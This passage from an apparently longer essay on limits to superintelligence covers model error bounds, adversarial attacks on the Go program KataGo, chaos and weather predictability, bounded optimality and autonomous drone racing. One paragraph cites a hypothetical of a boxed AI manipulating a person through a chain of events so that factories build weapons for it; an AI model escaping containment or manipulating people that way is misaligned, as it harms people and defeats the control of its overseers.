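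The model gives a probability to each possible next state. To measure its error, we take the difference between each of these probabilities and the true one, ignore the signs, and add them up. The sum is called the L1 distance, and ε is the largest value it takes. If a model puts the chances of two outcomes at 50 and 50 per cent when they are really 51 and 49, the distance is 0.02. Suppose that the model is right about the rewards. Then its estimate of the total reward from any policy is wrong by at most

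$$\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

An agent that follows the policy its model recommends can lose at most twice this amount compared with the best policy. The factor of two arises because the model may both overestimate the value of the recommended policy and underestimate the value of the best one.

With ε = 0.02 and γ = 0.9, the estimate is wrong by at most 0.9, and the agent loses at most 1.8 out of a possible 10. With γ = 0.99, the same model's estimate could be wrong by as much as 99, and the bound on the loss is 198. This bound guarantees nothing, because the agent can't lose more than 100.

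The lemma overstates the possible loss partly because, as Lobel and Parr explain, it adds the same amount of misplaced probability at every step, until the total exceeds 1. They instead track the overlap between the model's forecast and the truth, which shrinks at each step but never falls below zero. Their limit on the estimate's error is the tightest possible. Doubling it gives a maximum loss of 1.65 out of 10 for γ = 0.9, but still 99.5 out of 100 for γ = 0.99.

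These figures are upper bounds, and how much an agent actually loses depends on where its errors are. For example, a workshop might have to choose between two machines, each of which earns 1 a month until it breaks down for good. Machine A never breaks down, while machine B has a 2 per cent chance of doing so each month. The workshop's model gives both machines a 1 per cent chance, so ε is 0.02 and the machines look equally good. If γ is 0.99 and the workshop picks B, it can expect a total of 34 instead of 100.

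| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest possible total | 10 | 100 |
| Maximum loss by the simulation lemma | 1.8 | 198 |
| Maximum loss by Lobel and Parr's bound | 1.65 | 99.5 |
| Loss from choosing machine B | 1.5 | 66 |

An error of one percentage point can therefore make an agent lose two thirds of what it could have had. If the workshop could replace a broken machine for free after a month without earnings, the expected total would be 98, even though machine B would be just as unreliable and the model just as wrong. The loss was so large in the original case because the mistake was irreversible. The lemma's bound is the same in both cases because it depends only on γ and ε.

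### Why a wrong model can still give the right choice

To make good decisions, an agent needs a model that ranks its options correctly, which is much less demanding than describing them correctly. If I take an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 30 per cent, I will make the same decision whether my forecast is 60 per cent or 90.

When a small error does change a single choice, the options were usually almost equally good. Nayebi gives a formula for how much a wrong choice between two actions reduces the chance of success, as a share of the best available chance. If the actions succeed 51 and 49 per cent of the time, always picking the worse one reduces the chance by about 4 per cent. If they succeed 90 and 10 per cent of the time, the reduction is 89 per cent, but a model would have to be very bad to confuse them. The workshop is an exception because its options differ only slightly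 in any one month and the difference builds up over years.

An agent can also make good decisions with a model that leaves out most of the world's detail. Researchers call two models *value equivalent* if they give the same values to the plans under consideration, however much they differ otherwise. DeepMind's program MuZero relies on this idea. It learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games without access to the rules, and reached superhuman strength at Go. It plans with a model that it learned for itself. The model predicts rewards, good moves and how well things are likely to turn out, but it does not have to reproduce the board or the screen.

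So although every model leaves something out, the omissions don't necessarily lead to worse decisions. A model should leave out what makes no difference to any decision. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) makes the more general point that what a model represents can depend on what is useful for predicting and deciding. Leaving details out helps a specialist more than a generalist, because a detail that is irrelevant to one goal may be crucial to another. A superintelligence would need to be ready for a great many goals, so it could leave out less than MuZero does.

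Agents can also correct their errors as they go. Suppose a ship's compass is wrong by one degree. If the navigator sets a course for a harbour 100 kilometres away and never checks it, the ship will miss by about 1.7 kilometres. With the same compass, if the navigator finds the ship's position every kilometre and sets a new course for the harbour each time, the ship will miss by about 20 metres. This is *closed-loop control*, in which an agent acts, observes the result and adjusts, instead of following a plan fixed in advance.

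Closed-loop control weakens the argument that deadlines lead to bad choices. An agent has to make its first move before its model is perfect, but it seldom has to make all its moves then. It can start with a rough model and use the results of its moves to improve both the model and the plan.

Correction also has limits. Conant and Ashby point out that a regulator which responds only to errors must wait for an error to occur, so it can never remove all variation. In their example, a cow whose brain reacted only to blood temperature would generate more heat only after its blood had cooled. Normally the cow's skin detects cold air first and its body reacts before the blood cools, which requires some connection between cold air and what will follow. Correction also fails when the damage is permanent, as with the workshop's machine, or when errors grow faster than the agent can respond, as they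 can in chaotic systems. Even an agent with an accurate model and good observations still has to compute a plan.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

The game of Go offers striking evidence that a model's errors can be disastrous. KataGo, a Go program, is normally much stronger than any human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs solely to beat it. These adversaries played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned which moves it handled badly. They then won more than 97 per cent of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

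The adversaries beat KataGo even though they play Go badly enough that human amateurs can easily beat them. In the best-known attack, the adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around one of the adversary's own groups, then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training. Human experts learned it and used it to consistently beat superhuman programs without a computer's help.

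The weakness has been hard to remove. Wang and colleagues found that it persisted in versions of KataGo that had trained against the attack. In 2024 some of the same researchers tested three defences. They trained one program on hand-made dangerous positions, trained another through repeated rounds against new adversaries, and built a third with a different type of neural network from the usual one. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three, mostly with variations on the ring.

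These results support the premise that every model is wrong somewhere, even under conditions that should favour the machine. KataGo has the exact rules of Go and the full board position, so it can simulate any sequence of moves perfectly. Its mistakes come from its learned judgement of which positions are good. That judgement was reliable enough to make it superhuman in ordinary play, but it still contained a serious error after an enormous number of training games. Most decisions outside games involve worse information, and some involve opponents who will deliberately look for such errors. A low average error gives little protection against them. Closed-loop control did not help either, because by the time KataGo could observe its mistake, the stones were lost.

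The results do not show that machines are stuck near the human level. The adversaries could train indefinitely against a fixed copy of KataGo. A person who lost to the same trick several times would start to watch for it, but the fixed copy could not. People may have comparable blind spots, but nobody can copy a Go champion and play millions of games against the copy to find them. The comparison does suggest that machines need to learn from their losses while in use, as people do.

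KataGo's error is also avoidable. Human experts looking at the same board, under the same rules, can see that the ring is in danger. A program that avoided the error would be stronger than KataGo, so KataGo had not reached the highest attainable level in Go.

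## How far ahead can anything be predicted?

A better program would have avoided KataGo's mistake. But even a perfect program could not predict some systems for long, though their rules are as exact as those of Go. In these *chaotic* systems, tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially, so any error in measuring the present soon spoils the forecast. Heninger and Johnson base their case for limits on superintelligence mainly on chaos.

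### How errors grow

Take two copies of a chaotic system that differ at the start by a small amount ε. After a time t, they differ by about

$$\varepsilon\, e^{\lambda t}$$

Here λ, the *Lyapunov exponent*, measures how fast small differences grow. If λ is 0.69 per day, they double every day. The growth stops once the copies are as different as two states picked at random.

A forecast behaves like one of these copies. It starts from a measured state that is wrong by ε, and it drifts away from the real system at the same rate even if the model is perfect. If we can tolerate an error of δ, the forecast remains useful for a time

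$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\ln\frac{\delta}{\varepsilon}$$

When δ is the typical difference between two random states, T is the *prediction horizon*, the time after which the forecast is no better than the long-run average.

Because the horizon grows only with the logarithm of the measurements' precision, extending a forecast takes much better measurements. If errors double every day, halving the initial error gains one day, however long the horizon already was. Measurements a thousand times better gain about ten days. But the formula alone sets no absolute limit, because good enough measurements would give any horizon we like. There is an absolute limit only if something stops the initial error ε from shrinking further, as in pinball, or if smaller errors grow faster than larger ones, as in the weather.

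### Twelve bounces

*AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), from AI Impacts, which also published Heninger and Johnson's post, uses pinball as its example of a game in which no intelligence could plan far ahead. The ball's motion is simple geometry, so we can calculate how far ahead it can be predicted. Suppose the ball bounces without friction between three round posts, each with a radius of 2 centimetres and at least 5 centimetres from the next.

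If the ball is a distance d to one side of its expected path, it hits a post of radius R at a point where the surface is angled differently by at least d/R radians. Reflection doubles this difference, so the ball's new direction is off by at least 2d/R. After crossing a gap of length L, the ball is off course by at least 2Ld/R, which is 5d for these posts.

So each bounce multiplies the error by at least five. An error of 0.1 millimetres, about the thickness of a sheet of paper, exceeds the radius of a post after four bounces, so the player can no longer tell whether the ball will hit the next post. With measurements a million times better, accurate to the width of an atom, the player reaches that point after 12 bounces. The exact gain is ln(1,000,000)/ln 5, or about 8.6 bounces.

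Heninger and Johnson argue that nobody, however intelligent, can improve on atomic precision. They appeal to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, by which fixing an object's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain. If they are right, chaos amplifies this uncertainty about atoms until it limits what any mind can know about visible objects.

The uncertainty principle is less strict than this for an object as heavy as a pinball. A rough calculation for an 80-gram ball gives a limit near 10⁻¹⁷ metres, a ten-millionth of the width of an atom, which would allow about 22 bounces. In practice, the jostling of atoms in the ball and the posts would keep the horizon much closer to 12 bounces. No intelligence could predict 30 bounces on either figure, so the difference hardly matters to the argument.

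Prediction therefore has a limit, but that limit is above the human level. A player who can judge the ball's position to within 0.1 millimetres can foresee about three bounces. A machine with perfect instruments could foresee several times as many, though each extra bounce would require five times the precision.

Some facts about a chaotic system also remain predictable beyond the horizon. For example, we may know how often the ball hits each post without knowing where it will be after 30 bounces. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence could be better than we are at predicting such statistics. They add that these predictions aren't always possible, because in some systems the statistics change chaotically, and in others they depend on how the system started.

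### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Scientists have studied how far ahead the weather can be predicted more than they have for any other chaotic system. They have long put the limit at about two weeks and usually credit this figure to the meteorologist Edward Lorenz. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces it instead to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues. The figure came from extrapolating the growth of errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere, where they doubled every five days.

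In 1969 Lorenz gave a reason to think that no improvement in measurement could remove the limit on how far ahead weather can be forecast. Errors in small features such as individual clouds grow much faster than errors in large ones such as storm systems, and they spread to the larger features. Suppose that measuring the large features gives five days of useful forecast, that measuring features half the size adds two and a half days, and that each further halving adds half as many days as the one before. The total never reaches ten days, however fine the measurements. This is the butterfly effect in its strict sense, and it is stronger than ordinary chaos, in which each halving of the error adds the same amount of time to the forecast.

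Lorenz's model left out important atmospheric processes, and later estimates of the forecasting limit are somewhat longer than his. Vonich and Hakim cite an estimate that reducing today's starting errors to a tenth would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. Other researchers ran detailed simulations twice from almost identical states, and the difference between the runs stopped growing after 17 days in the mid-latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Averaging many forecasts cancels some of the random errors and gives some skill up to about 23 days.

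### What machine learning changed

Machine-learning weather models are neural networks trained on about 40 years of reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physical model. The network takes the current state of the atmosphere and predicts the state some hours later, often 6 or 24. It then uses that prediction as the input for the next step.

There were once good reasons to think that weather could not be forecast from past data alone. One estimate held that it would take 10³⁰ years of records. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that such estimates assumed the forecaster would look up the most similar weather in the past and see what came next. Neural networks instead learn a general rule for how weather develops, and can apply what they learn in one region to another, so people were wrong to treat the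 estimate as a limit on all methods.

Forecasters often score these models by anomaly correlation, which compares predicted and actual departures from normal weather for the time of year. A perfect forecast scores 1, and 0.6 is the usual threshold for a useful one. The scores below are for the pressure pattern about five kilometres up. Pangu-Weather and GraphCast are machine-learning models.

| Measurement | Days ahead | Possible in advance? |
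|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Weather in 1-hour steps, until the score falls to 0.6 | 2.0 | Yes |
| Pangu-Weather in 24-hour steps, until the score falls to 0.6 | 9.3 | Yes |
| GraphCast from fitted starting states, until the score falls to 0.6 | 27.5 | No |
| GraphCast from fitted starting states, until the skill is no longer statistically significant | 33 | No |

The last two rows come from Vonich and Hakim's attempt to test the two-week limit. They started GraphCast from the reanalysis, compared its forecast with the weather that followed, and calculated how to change the starting state to reduce the error. They repeated this many times, beginning with the first two days and gradually extending the period. They did this for 14-day forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020, and for 32-day forecasts from 61 of those times.

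The fitted starting states reduced the error at ten days by 86 per cent on average, and by at least 77 per cent in every case. In the 32-day group, the forecasts were about as accurate at 15 days as ordinary ones at five. The changes to the starting states were no larger than the usual uncertainty about the state of the atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim conclude that some starting states give skilful forecasts far beyond two weeks. They think this is easiest to explain if small-scale errors affect the large-scale weather less than Lorenz's argument requires.

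### Why fitted starting states are not forecasts

Nobody could have made these predictions at the time, because finding the starting state required knowing the next month's weather. Vonich and Hakim say so, and leave open whether anyone could find such states in advance. A forecaster in 2020 had many starting states that were equally consistent with the observations and no way to tell which would turn out best.

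There is also reason to expect fitting to succeed in a chaotic system, because small changes to the starting state have large effects later. Someone who knows the outcome can adjust the starting state to bring the model closer to it, and can even use an error in the starting state to cancel an error in the model, so a good fit does not show that the fitted state is closer to the truth. This freedom is limited, because the starting state contained only about 1.6 per cent as many numbers as the 32-day sequence it had to reproduce.

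Vonich and Hakim tested whether the fitted states were simply more accurate by giving them to a different model, Pangu-Weather. If they were, Pangu-Weather should have benefited about as much as GraphCast. At four days, the fitted states reduced GraphCast's error by 62 per cent but Pangu-Weather's by only 21 per cent. Part of the gap may be due to Pangu-Weather being unable to use everything in GraphCast's input, but much of the improvement still seems to have been specific to GraphCast.

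In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting state alone and fitted a small correction to GraphCast itself. Over ten days this reduced the forecast loss, the measure of error GraphCast was trained on, by 76 per cent, compared with 79 per cent from fitting the starting state and 80 per cent from fitting both. The method therefore couldn't show whether the original forecasts had failed because of a wrong starting state or a wrong model.

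They then accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. Under this rule, the starting state on its own improved GraphCast's forecasts of the pressure pattern by 31 per cent instead of 79. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less sure that their 30-day result shows a longer natural limit, because they do not know where overfitting begins.

### Forecasting better by leaving things out

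Another reason for caution is that these models seem to lack the butterfly effect. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues made very small changes to the starting state, the differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two in a physical model, but much more slowly in the learned models. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) found that four newer models, which produce a range of possible forecasts, also did not reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors well. The test covered only one five-day period in June 2021.

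Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which leave out the smallest and fastest motions. They tested the idea on a simple artificial system with eight slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, predicted them well and showed no butterfly effect. Networks trained on the full data showed something like it, but their forecasts were about seven times worse. Versions of Pangu-Weather with different time steps follow the same pattern. The 1-hour version behaves more like a physical model than the 24-hour one, but its forecasts stay useful for two days instead of nine.

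The networks apparently learn the average effect of small motions on large ones without tracking the small motions, whose errors grow fastest. So a less complete model can give better forecasts. Anyone who argues that predictions will be poor because models are incomplete has to account for this.

The 30-day result may mean that the real atmosphere is predictable that far ahead, or that GraphCast learned an atmosphere that is smoother and more predictable than the real one. Vonich and Hakim's comparison gives some support to the first reading, because they checked the forecasts against a record of the real weather, not another simulation. These experiments do not establish whether the limit for large-scale weather is two weeks or considerably more.

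### Weather forecasting in 2026

Learned weather models outperform the best physics-based ones on many standard measures while using a small fraction of the computing power. Hassanzadeh and colleagues report that leading forecasting centres are bringing them into operational use, and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has developed one called AIFS. The models still have serious weaknesses, including failing to predict extremes unlike any in their training data.

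*Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes AI weather models as excellent up to about 15 days. To see what happens later, the researchers ran nine models for two simulated years. FourCastNet's values began to grow without limit after eight or nine days, and GraphCast's after nine months or more, depending on the variable. Pangu-Weather's values stayed bounded, but its output gradually lost the seasons. Aurora was the most stable, though this doesn't mean it could predict the weather that far ahead. When the researchers gave it the weather of 1 January with the date set to 1 June, its output shifted to June weather within days. It had learned what weather is normal for each season, which remains useful after a forecast of particular days has failed.

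Single weather forecasts today stop being useful after roughly ten days. AI Impacts wrote in 2023 that predicting the weather more than ten days ahead is impossible, but that is too strong a claim about what any intelligence could do. Even the traditional estimates of the limit are longer than ten days.

### Plans that need no forecast

Critics of Heninger and Johnson mostly accept the mathematics of chaos but deny that chaos limits achievement as much as it limits prediction. They reply in part that chaos limits people too, so the argument again needs the human-proximity premise, which in this case is that humanity has already found nearly all the predictable patterns in the world. Anyone who expects science to keep advancing should doubt that premise.

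The critics also point out that an able planner chooses plans that do not depend on unpredictable events. A couple planning a wedding cannot know whether it will rain on a particular afternoon next June, but they can hire a hall. Similarly, pinball experts catch the ball on a flipper and aim for ramps that return it to them, so they rarely need to predict how it would bounce among the posts. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the 12-bounce limit about how many points a player can score.

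AI Impacts gives an example of a plan that chaos rules out. An AI locked in a box says something that slightly changes your tone of voice in your next conversation, which sets off a chain of events that ends with factories building weapons for the AI. No intelligence could foresee such a chain, but a capable AI would have no reason to rely on it if it could achieve the same thing by paying someone or asking for help. AI Impacts treats the story as a side issue and says that intelligence gives some advantage even where there is chaos.

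A robust plan can cost more, as the hall does compared with the garden, and some goals have no robust plan. For example, a trader who must bet today on New York's temperature in 40 days cannot avoid forecasting it. A limit on prediction therefore need not limit success to the same degree, and how much it does depends on the alternatives the task allows.

### Controlling what nobody can predict

One form of closed-loop control can sometimes steer a chaotic system long past its prediction horizon. A chaotic system has many paths that it could follow forever if nothing disturbed it, but the smallest disturbance makes it leave them. The controller waits until the system comes close to one of these paths, then gives it a small push back whenever it begins to stray. Small pushes are enough because the system would almost follow the path by itself.

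Suppose a magnet under the pinball table could nudge the ball between bounces, using a camera that locates the ball to within 0.1 millimetres. If the magnet corrected the path after every bounce, the error would grow to about half a millimetre before each correction. The ball could stay on course for thousands of bounces, although nobody could predict even five without the magnet. If the magnet corrected the path only every third bounce, the error would reach 12.5 millimetres, which might still be manageable. At every fourth bounce, it would reach 62.5 millimetres, and the ball may already have missed a post.

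The controller therefore needs to predict only as far as its next correction. It needs a good model of how the system behaves near the chosen path and a way to push the system in the right place. It must observe and act before the error becomes too large to reverse, and it can never stop for long. Its pushes must be at least as large as its measurement errors, because it cannot detect and correct smaller deviations.

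Reacting quickly can matter more here than predicting far ahead. A ball moving at one metre a second crosses the gap between two posts in 50 milliseconds. A person takes about 200 milliseconds to react, by which time the ball has crossed four gaps. A machine that reacts in ten milliseconds could correct the ball's course in every gap, so it could keep the ball in play among the posts when a person could not, even though both face the same limit on prediction.

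The atmosphere is much harder to control. AI Impacts notes that people can influence it a little, for example by seeding clouds, but would have to adjust their efforts daily as the errors grew. If differences double every day, the effect of a push grows about a thousandfold in ten days, but so does the effect of every unmeasured gust, so a controller would need extremely detailed observations to know which push to make. Unpredictability does not rule out control in principle, but the instruments and machinery required may be far beyond anything available.

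### Can an agent know its own horizon?

Ganguly (2025) proposes a further limit in *Dual Computational Horizons*. An agent may be unable to predict beyond some time, and may also be unable to work out what that time is. Knowing this horizon would help a planner judge when to stop trusting its forecasts.

The argument combines chaos with results from logic. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that is capable of arithmetic, and whose axioms a computer could list, contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Ganguly defines an agent's horizon as the longest time for which its predictions stay within a given error from every possible starting state. To calculate its horizon, the agent would have to check its predictor against all those states, for every length of time.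 Ganguly argues that, because of Turing's result, no agent can do this for arbitrary chaotic environments.

Ganguly only sketches a proof, and says that the paper claims no new results about incompleteness or chaos. The sketch has a gap. Showing that a problem is as hard as Turing's normally requires showing how a solution to it would also solve Turing's, and Ganguly does not do this. The paper's own formula for error growth even seems to make the task easier. Under that formula, the error must exceed the tolerance no later than some time T, so an agent that knows the values in the formula never has to check beyond T. The general claim might still be true, because some environments contain computers whose behaviour nobody can determine in advance.

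Even a complete proof would show only that no single method can find the horizon in every environment. An agent could still find it in a particular environment, or estimate it well enough to act on. Weather forecasters estimate it by comparing thousands of old forecasts with what happened. This tells them how far ahead their present methods are useful, but not how far ahead the best possible method would be, which Vonich and Hakim were trying to find out. People have no general procedure for answering that question either.

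## Does having to decide in real time limit intelligence?

An agent may have a good enough model to work out what to do but not enough time. According to the argument from modelling, this is a reason intelligence must have a ceiling, because deadlines arrive before anyone has finished thinking. Every agent does face such deadlines, but a deadline that leaves one agent no time to think may leave a faster one plenty, and it matters much less to an agent that did most of its thinking in advance.

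### Rationality that counts the cost of thinking

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, by the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian, argues that outside trivial environments no agent can always take the action with the highest expected value, given what it knows, because choosing an action takes computation and computation takes time. Economists and philosophers have traditionally called an agent rational only if it does this. AI researchers long settled for programs that eventually find the action that was best when they started thinking. A chess program can meet this standard even if it takes 10⁵⁰ times too long to choose a move.

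The economist Herbert Simon proposed studying how agents decide when their time and powers of deliberation are limited. He concentrated on *satisficing*, which means searching until one finds an option that meets a preset "aspiration level", and then stopping. Suppose someone looking for a flat gives each one a score out of 100, all scores are equally likely, and each viewing takes time and trouble worth two points. The best aspiration level is then 80. Once they have found a flat that scores 80, the next has a 20 per cent chance of being better, by ten points on average, so the expected gain from another viewing is two points, which only matches the time and trouble it takes. If each viewing took eight points' worth of time and trouble, the best level would fall to 60, and if it took a fifth of a point's worth, the best level would rise to about 94. The less time and trouble each viewing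 takes, the better the flat one should hold out for.

In 1971 I. J. Good, who had earlier described the ultraintelligent machine, proposed a standard he called type II rationality, "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". A chess player who met this standard would analyse whatever was most likely to improve the move, and stop when further analysis was no longer worth the time. But deciding what to analyse and when to stop also takes time, and Russell and Subramanian point out that this problem is often harder than choosing the move.

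They avoid the difficulty by asking for the best program instead of the best thoughts or actions. Let M be a machine, L_M the finite set of programs it can run, and E the class of environments it will face. V is the expected value that a program l achieves when it runs on M in those environments. The *bounded-optimal* program is the one that makes this value as high as possible:

$$l^{*} = \arg\max_{l \in L_M} V(l, M, E)$$

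A bounded-optimal agent does not have to work out from scratch how long to think, because its program already settles that. The program may consist of crude rules of thumb, if these do better than anything else the machine could run in time. The definition does not guarantee that anyone can find this program, but Russell and Subramanian show how to construct it for a simple class of machines, using an automated mail-sorting facility as their example.

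Bounded optimality is relative to the machine. The best program for a pocket calculator and the best program for a data centre are both bounded-optimal, but the data centre's program achieves far more. If a new machine can run every program the old one could, but faster, its best program will be at least as good, since it can wait when waiting is useful. The definition implies that each machine has a limit, but not that any of these limits is at the human level.

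Cognitive scientists apply the same idea to people in *resource-rational analysis*. They ask which mental strategy would make the best use of the brain's limited time and processing power, and compare it with what people do. Some apparent biases then look like sensible shortcuts. But even if people were perfectly bounded-optimal, this would show only that no other strategies would work better on a human brain, and a different machine might still do better.

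An agent often doesn't know when its deadline will come, but a faster machine can make up for this. Russell and Subramanian construct programs that, given a machine faster by some fixed factor, do as well under any time limit as programs designed for that limit. One such program runs a version designed for one second, then versions for two, four and eight seconds, and so on, and acts on the latest completed result when time runs out. At worst, that result comes from a version designed for about a quarter of the available time, so a machine four times as fast could do as well as the original machine running a program designed for the actual deadline.

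### A fast thinker and a slow one

A simple example shows what time pressure does to the gap between two agents. Suppose that after t seconds of thought, the quality of an agent's decision is

$$1 - e^{-t/\tau}$$

Quality starts at 0 and approaches 1, with each further second adding less than the one before. The constant τ measures how slowly the agent thinks, since it is the time the agent takes to reach a quality of about 0.63. If each second also costs c, the agent should stop when another second would add less than it costs, which happens at

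$$t^{*} = \tau \ln\frac{1}{c\tau}$$

If cτ is 1 or more, the agent should act at once. The table compares a slow thinker (τ = 10 seconds) with a fast one (τ = 1 second). The net result is the quality of the decision minus the loss from delay.

| Cost per second | Slow thinker's time | Slow thinker's net result | Fast thinker's time | Fast thinker's net result | Fast thinker's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
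| 0.001 | 46.1 s | 0.94 | 6.9 s | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| 0.02 | 16.1 s | 0.48 | 3.9 s | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| 0.08 | 2.2 s | 0.02 | 2.5 s | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0 s | 0 | 0.7 s | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0 s | 0 | 0 s | 0 | 0 |

When the penalty for each second of thinking is small, both agents think until they have a nearly perfect answer, and being ten times faster helps very little. As the penalty rises, the slow thinker has to stop sooner and the gap between their results widens. The gap is largest at a penalty of about 0.08 per second. Above that, it narrows, because the fast thinker's result keeps falling while the slow thinker already gains almost nothing from thinking. Once the penalty reaches 1 per second, neither gains anything by thinking.

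Deadlines therefore lower the performance of both agents, but over a wide range of time limits they lower the slower agent's performance more. If machines think faster than people about some task, moderate time pressure favours the machines. The gap closes only when the time limit is so short that neither can benefit from thinking.

The example assumes that the agents would eventually reach the same answer and differ only in speed. Either agent could be the machine. If a program needs ten minutes to calculate something that a person sees at a glance, the program is the slower agent, and a deadline will hurt it more.

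### Thinking before the question arises

A deadline limits only the thinking an agent does after a question arises. A child who has learned the multiplication table can answer "seven times eight" at once, because the child did the work earlier. Doing work beforehand to make later decisions fast is called *amortised computation*, and training a neural network is a large-scale form of it. Genewein and colleagues note that a large enough network, given enough training data, can store solutions computed beforehand.

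DeepMind's AlphaZero combined this kind of preparation with search. It learned chess by playing against itself, starting with no knowledge beyond the rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish, a leading conventional program, examined 70 million. AlphaZero did not lose a game in their match. It could search far fewer positions because it had learned in training which ones were worth examining.

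In 2024 Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind removed the search as well. They trained a network with 270 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, to predict how Stockfish would rate each move. The network rates every legal move in the current position and plays the best, without working through what might follow. It reached a rating of 2895 on the website Lichess in blitz chess, in which players have a few minutes for the whole game. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) describes the network as grandmaster-level.

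*Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) does not use the word "grandmaster", because the same network was rated only 2299 in a tournament against chess programs. Ratings from different groups of players are not strictly comparable, but the difference is large. On the usual scale, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as many points. The network may have done better against people partly because they were short of time and overlooked mistakes that programs punish, as the example of the two thinkers would suggest.

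Researchers have since built other networks that play with little or no search. According to *Beyond Search-Imitation*, the best of them play as well as a human master. One of the strongest, Chessformer, learned partly by predicting which moves a search program would examine most. The paper argues that imitating search is not the ideal way to prepare a network to play without it, and develops a way to train Chessformer further.

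Programs that search remain stronger. In April 2026 Stockfish was rated 3652 on a list for computer programs, and Leela Chess Zero, which combines a network with search, was rated 3444. Extra thinking time still improves play, so deadlines remain a disadvantage even with amortised computation. But amortised computation lets a machine with almost no time to think beat nearly every human player.

Thinking time also helps little without the right preparation. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* reports no known case of a language model reaching competition level in chess by reasoning in words. Such a model can use far more computation on a move than the small network and still choose a worse one.

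### Racing drones against human champions

Drone racing tests amortised skill in the physical world, where sensors are unreliable and pausing to think leads to a crash. Pilots steer four-propeller drones through a course of gates, sometimes at over 100 kilometres an hour, using video from an onboard camera.

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld et al., 2023) describes races between an autonomous drone called Swift and three human champions. Swift's control network learned to fly in a simulator, where it was rewarded for moving towards the next gate and keeping that gate in view. The researchers then measured how the real drone and its sensors differed from the simulated ones, added these differences to the simulator and trained the network again. During a race, the network turned an estimate of the drone's position and motion into commands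 without comparing possible paths.

The course had seven gates on a 75-metre lap, and a race lasted three laps. The champions had a week to practise and flew drones with the same weight, shape and propulsion as Swift. Swift won five of nine races against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. It also flew the fastest race, by half a second. It lost ten races: four because it hit its opponent, four because it hit a gate, and only two because it was slower.

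Swift's quick reactions explain part of its success. It responded to new information in 40 milliseconds, compared with an average of 220 for expert pilots. A drone flying at 22 metres a second travels 0.9 metres in 40 milliseconds and 4.8 metres in 220. Swift also had sensors that measured its acceleration, which the pilots on the ground could not feel. But the pilots' cameras sent 120 images a second, while Swift's sent only 30.

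Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that Swift also optimised its path over a longer stretch of the course, whereas people plan at most about one gate ahead. Swift took tighter turns than the champions, and in one difficult manoeuvre it was slower at the start and end but faster overall. If Kaufmann and colleagues are right, amortised computation gave Swift some of the benefits of longer planning without the time that planning takes.

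In tests, some methods that plan a path in advance matched or beat Swift when the drone's dynamics were simple and its position was known exactly, but their performance collapsed when those conditions did not hold. Swift could use each new observation to choose its next command, an approach called closed-loop control.

Another controller beat the same three champions in time trials in June 2022, according to *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023). However, it relied on a motion-capture system in the hall that tracked its drone's position almost exactly. Kaufmann and colleagues call such comparisons unfair because human pilots have only the view from the drone. Swift used the motion-capture system to collect training data, but not in its races.

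The next contests took place outside the researchers' own laboratory. In April 2025 a league in Abu Dhabi held a tournament in which drones had to fly two laps of a course with 11 gates. The organisers supplied the autonomous drones, each with one camera and motion sensors, and allowed no outside positioning system. A team from Delft University of Technology won. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's control network, which has only three layers of 64 artificial neurons and updates the motor commands 500 times a second. The network can issue about 110 sets of commands in the time an expert pilot takes to react.

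The Delft drone beat three human world champions in a row. Its best time was 16.56 seconds, while the fastest human time in the published knockout results was 19.14. Those results give no finishing time for any of its three opponents, or for the Delft drone in the final, so these were not close races to the finish. Fast electronics alone were not enough to beat the pilots. At least two other AI teams lost to people in the first round without recording a time. A team that came third in the time trial for autonomous drones passed only 8 of 22 gates against a human, according to *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025).

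The Delft team had to choose between speed and reliability, and it raced its fastest network against the human pilots. Its most reliable network succeeded in about 88 per cent of 43 flights, but that network's best time was roughly 23 seconds, slower than several of the human times.

The league held another championship in January 2026, and this time a human won. ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026), a press release from the organisers, reports that the world champion MinChan Kim raced a drone from the Technology Innovation Institute in a best-of-nine final. Each had won four races when the drone hit a gate in the ninth and could not recover. The institute's team had flown the fastest autonomous lap of the championship, in 12.032 seconds.

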